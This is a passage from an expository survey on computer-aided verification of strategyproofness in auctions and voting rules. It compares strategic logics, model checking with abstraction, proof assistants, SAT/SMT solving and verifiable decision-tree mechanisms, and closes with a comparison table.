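*The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, which Galimullin and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, proposes a general theory of such updates. The theory is modelled on dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how announcements and other events change what agents know. One motivating question is whether a voting protocol stays secure after it switches from electing one winner to several.

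Their running example is a contract under which Anna and Brita swap assets. Originally, Anna can make sure that the swap goes through once both have deposited their assets. If an upgrade lets either party reject the swap, she no longer can. A formula of the form [add reject] not φ would express this, where φ states that Anna has this ability. The upgrade may well be an improvement, but it removes a guarantee that somebody may have relied on.

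A natural next step is to quantify over updates, for example to verify that no permitted change leads to an unsafe state. This may make the logic undecidable, since in dynamic epistemic logic even simple logics of announcements become undecidable when formulas can quantify over announcements. A program may also establish that some part of the model satisfies the goal without finding a short instruction that produces it, and designers need repairs they can understand. Galimullin and colleagues would like model checkers to return such a repair when a check fails, which existing tools for strategic logics do not do.

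The published update logics for game graphs build on Coalition Logic and ATL, so they lack the strategy variables that a general formula for strategyproofness needs. For a single known change, a designer can instead compute the new graph, redefine the honest strategies, and then evaluate DSE(s) on the graph. If a reform adds a ballot or a round of bidding, the old assignment does not specify what an honest agent does there, and no update operator can supply it.

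## Proof assistants, solvers and abstraction compared with strategic logics

A model checker's result for the second-price auction covers only the bidders and types in the model, whereas the hand proof covers any number of bidders and every possible bid. Several computer-based methods can give results as general as the hand proof, but each either requires more human work or applies to a narrower class of mechanisms.

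### Grouping bids into ranges

In *Abstractions for Model-Checking Game-theoretic Properties of Auctions* (2008), Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos applied the general-purpose model checker SPIN to the second-price auction. They wanted trading programs to check the rules of an unfamiliar auction site before bidding there. *Abstracting and verifying strategy-proofness for auction mechanisms* (2009) gives a longer account.

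Tadjouddine and colleagues first ran SPIN on the auction as it stood, with whole-number bids from 0 to 1,000. SPIN took 8.3 seconds with 600 bidders and ran out of memory with 700. The successful runs cannot have been full checks, although the paper describes them that way. With just 100 bidders there are 1,001<sup>100</sup> possible lists of bids, too many to check in the 1.2 seconds SPIN took. They ran SPIN in a mode that saves memory by hashing and can skip positions when two hashes collide.

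Two simplifications then removed the dependence on the number of bidders. Take one bidder, Ann, who values the painting at *v*.

- *Slicing* deletes every line of the program that cannot affect the property. The check concerns only Ann's utility, so the lines that compute her rivals' utilities can go.
- *Abstract values* replace exact bids by three ranges: below *v*, equal to *v* and above *v*. For the rivals, the program records only which of these ranges occur among their bids, which leaves seven possibilities however many rivals there are.

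With three ranges for Ann's own bid, there are 3 × 7 = 21 cases to check. SPIN needed 0.25 seconds and 3 MB of memory, or 0.31 seconds without slicing.

An abstraction is *sound* if every property that holds in the small model also holds in the original. Tadjouddine and colleagues argue that theirs is sound, but their proof covers only the grouping of bids. The program also groups utilities into ranges, one of which contains every amount from 0 up to, but not including, *v*. Under the second-price rule, if all the rivals bid between 0 and *v*, an honest bid and an exaggerated one win at the same price, and both utilities are in this range. The check can pass only if it treats two utilities in the same range as equally good. But then the first-price auction also passes, because Ann gets 0 if she wins honestly and more if she wins with a lower bid, and both amounts are in this range. The second-price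 auction is strategyproof, but the method as published would also approve the first-price auction, which is not. A reliable version would have to track whether the lie changes the price.

Even a sound abstraction can fail to confirm a true property, because a counterexample in the small model may not exist in the real auction. Someone also has to devise the ranges, and a different auction may need different ones. Tadjouddine and colleagues suggest that the designer publish the abstraction with the mechanism, so that bidders only have to run the check.

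### Comparing two runs of one program

Barthe and colleagues treat strategyproofness as a statement about two runs of the same program, which computes one bidder's utility. The bidder's true type is the same in both runs, but the bid equals the type in the first run and can be anything in the second. The goal is to prove that the first utility is at least as high as the second. Their tool, HOARe², checks both runs together, so the proof can use the fact that a price is the same in each.

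Their main example is a mechanism by Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian, which turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism. The algorithm alone might reward lying, so the mechanism replaces each agent's report before the algorithm sees it:

1. It draws some random types from the prior, called *replicas*, and inserts Ann's report among them at a random place.
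2. It draws an equal number of further types, called *surrogates*.
3. It runs a VCG auction in which the replicas compete for the surrogates. A surrogate is worth what a replica's owner could expect from the algorithm by reporting that surrogate's type.
4. Ann pays the VCG price for the surrogate matched to her report, and this surrogate goes into the algorithm in her place.

Honesty is best for Ann because VCG is strategyproof and because an honest agent's surrogate has the same probability distribution as a real type. The second fact means the values in step 3 correctly predict how the algorithm will treat her when the others are honest.

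Barthe and colleagues wrote the utility program and annotated it with the facts each part should satisfy. Automatic solvers then proved all but three of the resulting claims. The researchers proved two routine ones by hand in the proof assistant Coq. They proved the third, the fact about the distribution of surrogates, in another proof assistant, EasyCrypt, by rewriting the program in stages until it only drew a type from the prior. These three claims took the most time. Annotations were enough to verify the VCG mechanism itself.

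The proof covers any number of agents, any set of types and any algorithm, which a finite model could not. But it assumes that the mechanism can compute the expected values in step 3 exactly, and it takes some standard facts about averages as axioms.

General-purpose proof assistants usually take more work to use. Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2015) used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify that a VCG auction never charges negative prices and never allocates the same good twice. Isabelle could then generate an auction program from the verified definitions, which reduces the risk of programming errors. Barthe and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and did not cover incentives. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2018), by three of the same researchers, does cover incentives for a single good, with a machine-checked proof of Vickrey's theorem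 on the second-price auction. Proof assistants can also handle auctions with several rounds. Barthe and colleagues mention earlier work on the English auction, but warn that verifying even very simple auctions can require advanced skills.

Kerber and colleagues attribute the difference in effort to the choice of logic. Isabelle's higher-order logic can express statements about all auctions, but no algorithm can decide every statement in it, so a person has to guide the proof. Propositional logic has only true-or-false variables joined by words like "and", "or" and "not". It can express only finite problems, but a program can solve them without human guidance.

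### Searching through all possible rules

A *SAT solver* is a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that make a propositional formula true. It can determine whether *any* strategyproof rule has certain other properties, which is a broader question than a model checker can answer.

To see how, take two voters and three candidates, which gives 36 profiles of ballots. The formula has a variable for each profile and candidate, 108 in all, meaning "this profile elects this candidate". Some clauses require every profile to elect exactly one candidate. Strategyproofness adds clauses about pairs of profiles. Suppose voter 1 submits *a, b, c* in profile R, and profile R′ differs from R only in voter 1's ballot. One clause is then

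not (R elects *b*) or not (R′ elects *a*)

because otherwise a voter whose true ranking is *a, b, c* could gain by submitting the ballot in R′. There are 1,080 such clauses, counting repeats. Any values that satisfy the whole formula describe a strategyproof rule, and if no values do, no such rule exists. The solver does not have to go through the 3<sup>36</sup> possible rules, about 150 quadrillion, one at a time, because a single clause can exclude a huge number of them.

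A SAT solver is useful both when it finds a rule and when it shows that none exists. Brandt and Geist (2014), in *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*, studied rules that may elect several candidates at once and depend only on which candidate wins each pairwise majority vote. With seven candidates there are about 10<sup>959</sup> such rules. Whether a lie helps depends on how voters compare sets of winners. Under a cautious definition, a lie helps only if the voter likes every new winner at least as much as every old one. The solver found a rule that is strategyproof in this sense and more selective than the best one known. For a more demanding definition of strategyproofness, it showed that every such rule that meets it sometimes elects a candidate whom all voters rank below the same other candidate.

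Like synthesis from SL[F], the search looks for an unknown mechanism, but it covers only one-step rules with a fixed number of voters and alternatives. Researchers therefore prove separately that the result holds for other sizes. Kerber and colleagues trace this approach to Tang and Lin (2009), who checked Arrow's theorem by computer for two voters and three alternatives, then extended the result to other sizes by a hand-written induction.

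### Lotteries and efficiency

Drawing one ballot at random is strategyproof, but it causes problems if voters may rank candidates as equal. One natural extension picks voters in random order and lets each narrow down the candidates to their favourites among those left. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, give an example with four voters:

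- voter 1 likes *a* and *c* equally, and prefers them to *b* and *d*, also equal;
- voter 2 has the opposite preferences;
- voter 3 likes *a* and *d* best, then *b*, then *c*;
- voter 4 likes *b* and *c* best, then *a*, then *d*.

The extended rule is inefficient. It elects *a* and *b* with probability 7/24 each and *c* and *d* with probability 5/24 each. Tossing a coin between *a* and *b* would be just as good for voters 1 and 2 and better for voters 3 and 4, who would have the same chance of a favourite and no risk of their last choice.

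Brandl and colleagues proved that, with at least four voters and four alternatives, no rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike is both efficient and strategyproof. Their definition of strategyproofness is weak, which makes the theorem stronger. A lie counts as profitable only if it raises the voter's expected utility for every utility function that fits the voter's ranking.

Because the outcomes are probabilities, they used an *SMT solver*, which extends SAT solving to formulas with arithmetic. The unknowns are numbers such as the probability that *a* is elected under profile R. The constraints avoid utility functions by comparing, for each alternative *x*, the lotteries' chances of electing an alternative at least as good as *x*. One lottery is at least as good as another for every suitable utility function exactly when none of its chances is lower.

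Four voters and four alternatives give 31,640,625 profiles. Counting profiles that differ only in the names of voters or alternatives as one leaves 60,865, which was still too many. Brandl and colleagues therefore started from the example above and added only profiles reachable by a few small changes to the ballots. This is valid for an impossibility proof because if no rule can satisfy the constraints on a subset of the profiles, none can satisfy them on all profiles. The solver found a contradiction within minutes. The contradiction needs only 94 constraints on 47 profiles, not counting the trivial requirement that probabilities add up to 1.

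The impossibility extends to larger sizes because a suitable rule for a larger size would yield one for four voters and four alternatives, which the solver has ruled out. For example, a suitable rule for seven voters and six alternatives could be applied to the smaller case by adding three voters who are indifferent between all alternatives, and two alternatives that the original four voters all rank last. Efficiency gives the added alternatives probability 0, so the rule would choose only among the original four.

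### Aggregating rankings, and checking the solver

In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) applies the method to rules that output a full ranking, as when a hiring committee ranks applicants. Voters are assumed to prefer rankings that disagree with their own on fewer pairs. Under this assumption, voters can manipulate the *Kemeny rule*, which minimises the total number of disagreements. In one example with five voters, voter 4's true ranking is *b, c, d, a*. If voter 4 submits it, the rule returns *d, a, b, c*, which disagrees with it on four pairs. If voter 4 submits *c, b, d, a* instead, the rule returns *c, d, a, b*, which disagrees with the true ranking on only three.

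The theorem excludes every rule that is strategyproof, treats all voters alike, and ranks *x* above *y* whenever all voters do. It holds for five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, and for four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four. The solver proved two base cases, each in under a minute. The formula for five alternatives and two voters had 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses.

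Lederer extends these cases to more alternatives and to multiples of the original number of voters. The added alternatives go at the bottom of every ballot in a fixed order. The output must then keep them at the bottom in that order, so they do not affect any comparison. To multiply the number of voters, Lederer replaces each voter with several copies and changes the copies' ballots one after another. By strategyproofness, no single change brings the output closer to the original voter's true ranking, so all of them together don't either.

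These steps never turn an even number of voters into an odd one. With four alternatives, the solver found that suitable rules exist for three voters and for five, but not for four. A negative result for one size may therefore not hold for the next size up, so a designer needs a proof that extends it.

The base cases are too long to check comfortably by hand. For five alternatives and two voters, the smallest contradiction Lederer found involved about 200 profiles, and its readable version takes more than 20 pages and uses strategyproofness over 3,000 times. The other base case involves thousands of profiles and has no readable version. Eberl and Lederer (2026) confirmed the whole theorem in an Isabelle proof of the same title. For five alternatives and two voters, they used a fixed list of 198 profiles. Isabelle first proves that each clause follows from the definitions, which guards against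 mistakes in the program that generates the formula. It then imports the external solver's proof in the GRAT format and checks it. Isabelle also verifies the steps that extend the result to other sizes.

Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues used the same kind of import in *The Incompatibility of Strategy-Proofness and Representation in Party-Approval Multi-Winner Elections*, and they state that the final theorem does not depend on trusting any outside program. A reader still has to trust the definitions and Isabelle's small core. In *The Incompatibility of Fishburn-Strategyproofness and Pareto-Efficiency*, Brandt, Eberl and colleagues (2025) gave a machine-checked proof of a theorem whose earlier proof had relied on an unverified translation into SAT.

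### Mechanisms designed to be easy to check

Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, propose restricting mechanisms to those that a program can always check quickly. In their example, agents report where they live on a line, the mechanism decides where to build a facility, and each agent wants it as close as possible. They write each mechanism as a *decision tree*, which branches on conditions such as whether agent 1's report is at least agent 2's. Each branch ends in a *leaf*, which gives the facility's location as a weighted average of the reports.

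To check a tree, a program goes through each agent and each pair of leaves. It looks for locations where honesty leads to the first leaf, a lie leads to the second, and the lie brings the facility closer to the agent. Each search reduces to a few linear programs, which computers solve efficiently, so the whole check takes polynomial time in the size of the tree and the number of agents, even though the locations can be any real numbers.

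For instance, the tree for the average of all reports is a single leaf, and it fails the check. With agents at 0 and 1, the facility goes to 1/2, but the second agent can move it to 1 by reporting 2. The tree for the median of three reports passes the check.

The median of all the reports is strategyproof and minimises the total distance. But Brânzei and Procaccia prove that if the size of the tree may grow only polynomially with the number of agents *n*, the best deterministic mechanism can produce a total distance on the order of *n*/log *n* times the minimum. A randomised mechanism of polynomial size can bring the expected total distance within any fixed margin of the minimum, such as 1%, and no agent can gain by lying, however the random choices turn out.

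The table compares these methods with strategic logics.

| Method | What the result covers | Human work | Sizes | Several stages | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic logics, as in Maubert and colleagues | every strategy in one finite mechanism | model and formula; the check is automatic | fixed numbers of agents and types | yes | a manipulation if the check fails; otherwise they must rerun it |
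| SPIN with abstraction | every bid in one auction | finding a sound abstraction | any number of bidders | possible, but the published example has one step | the abstraction, by rerunning SPIN |
| Program verification and proof assistants | a mechanism or a whole family | program, annotations and the hardest proof steps | any number of agents and any types | yes, with more work | a formal proof |
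| SAT and SMT solvers | every rule of a given kind | encoding and the proof that extends the small case | a small case, then infinitely many sizes | no | a rule if one exists; otherwise a proof that none does |
| Decision trees | every real-valued report to one mechanism | writing the mechanism as a tree | a fixed number of agents | no | a manipulation if the check fails; otherwise a quick rerun |
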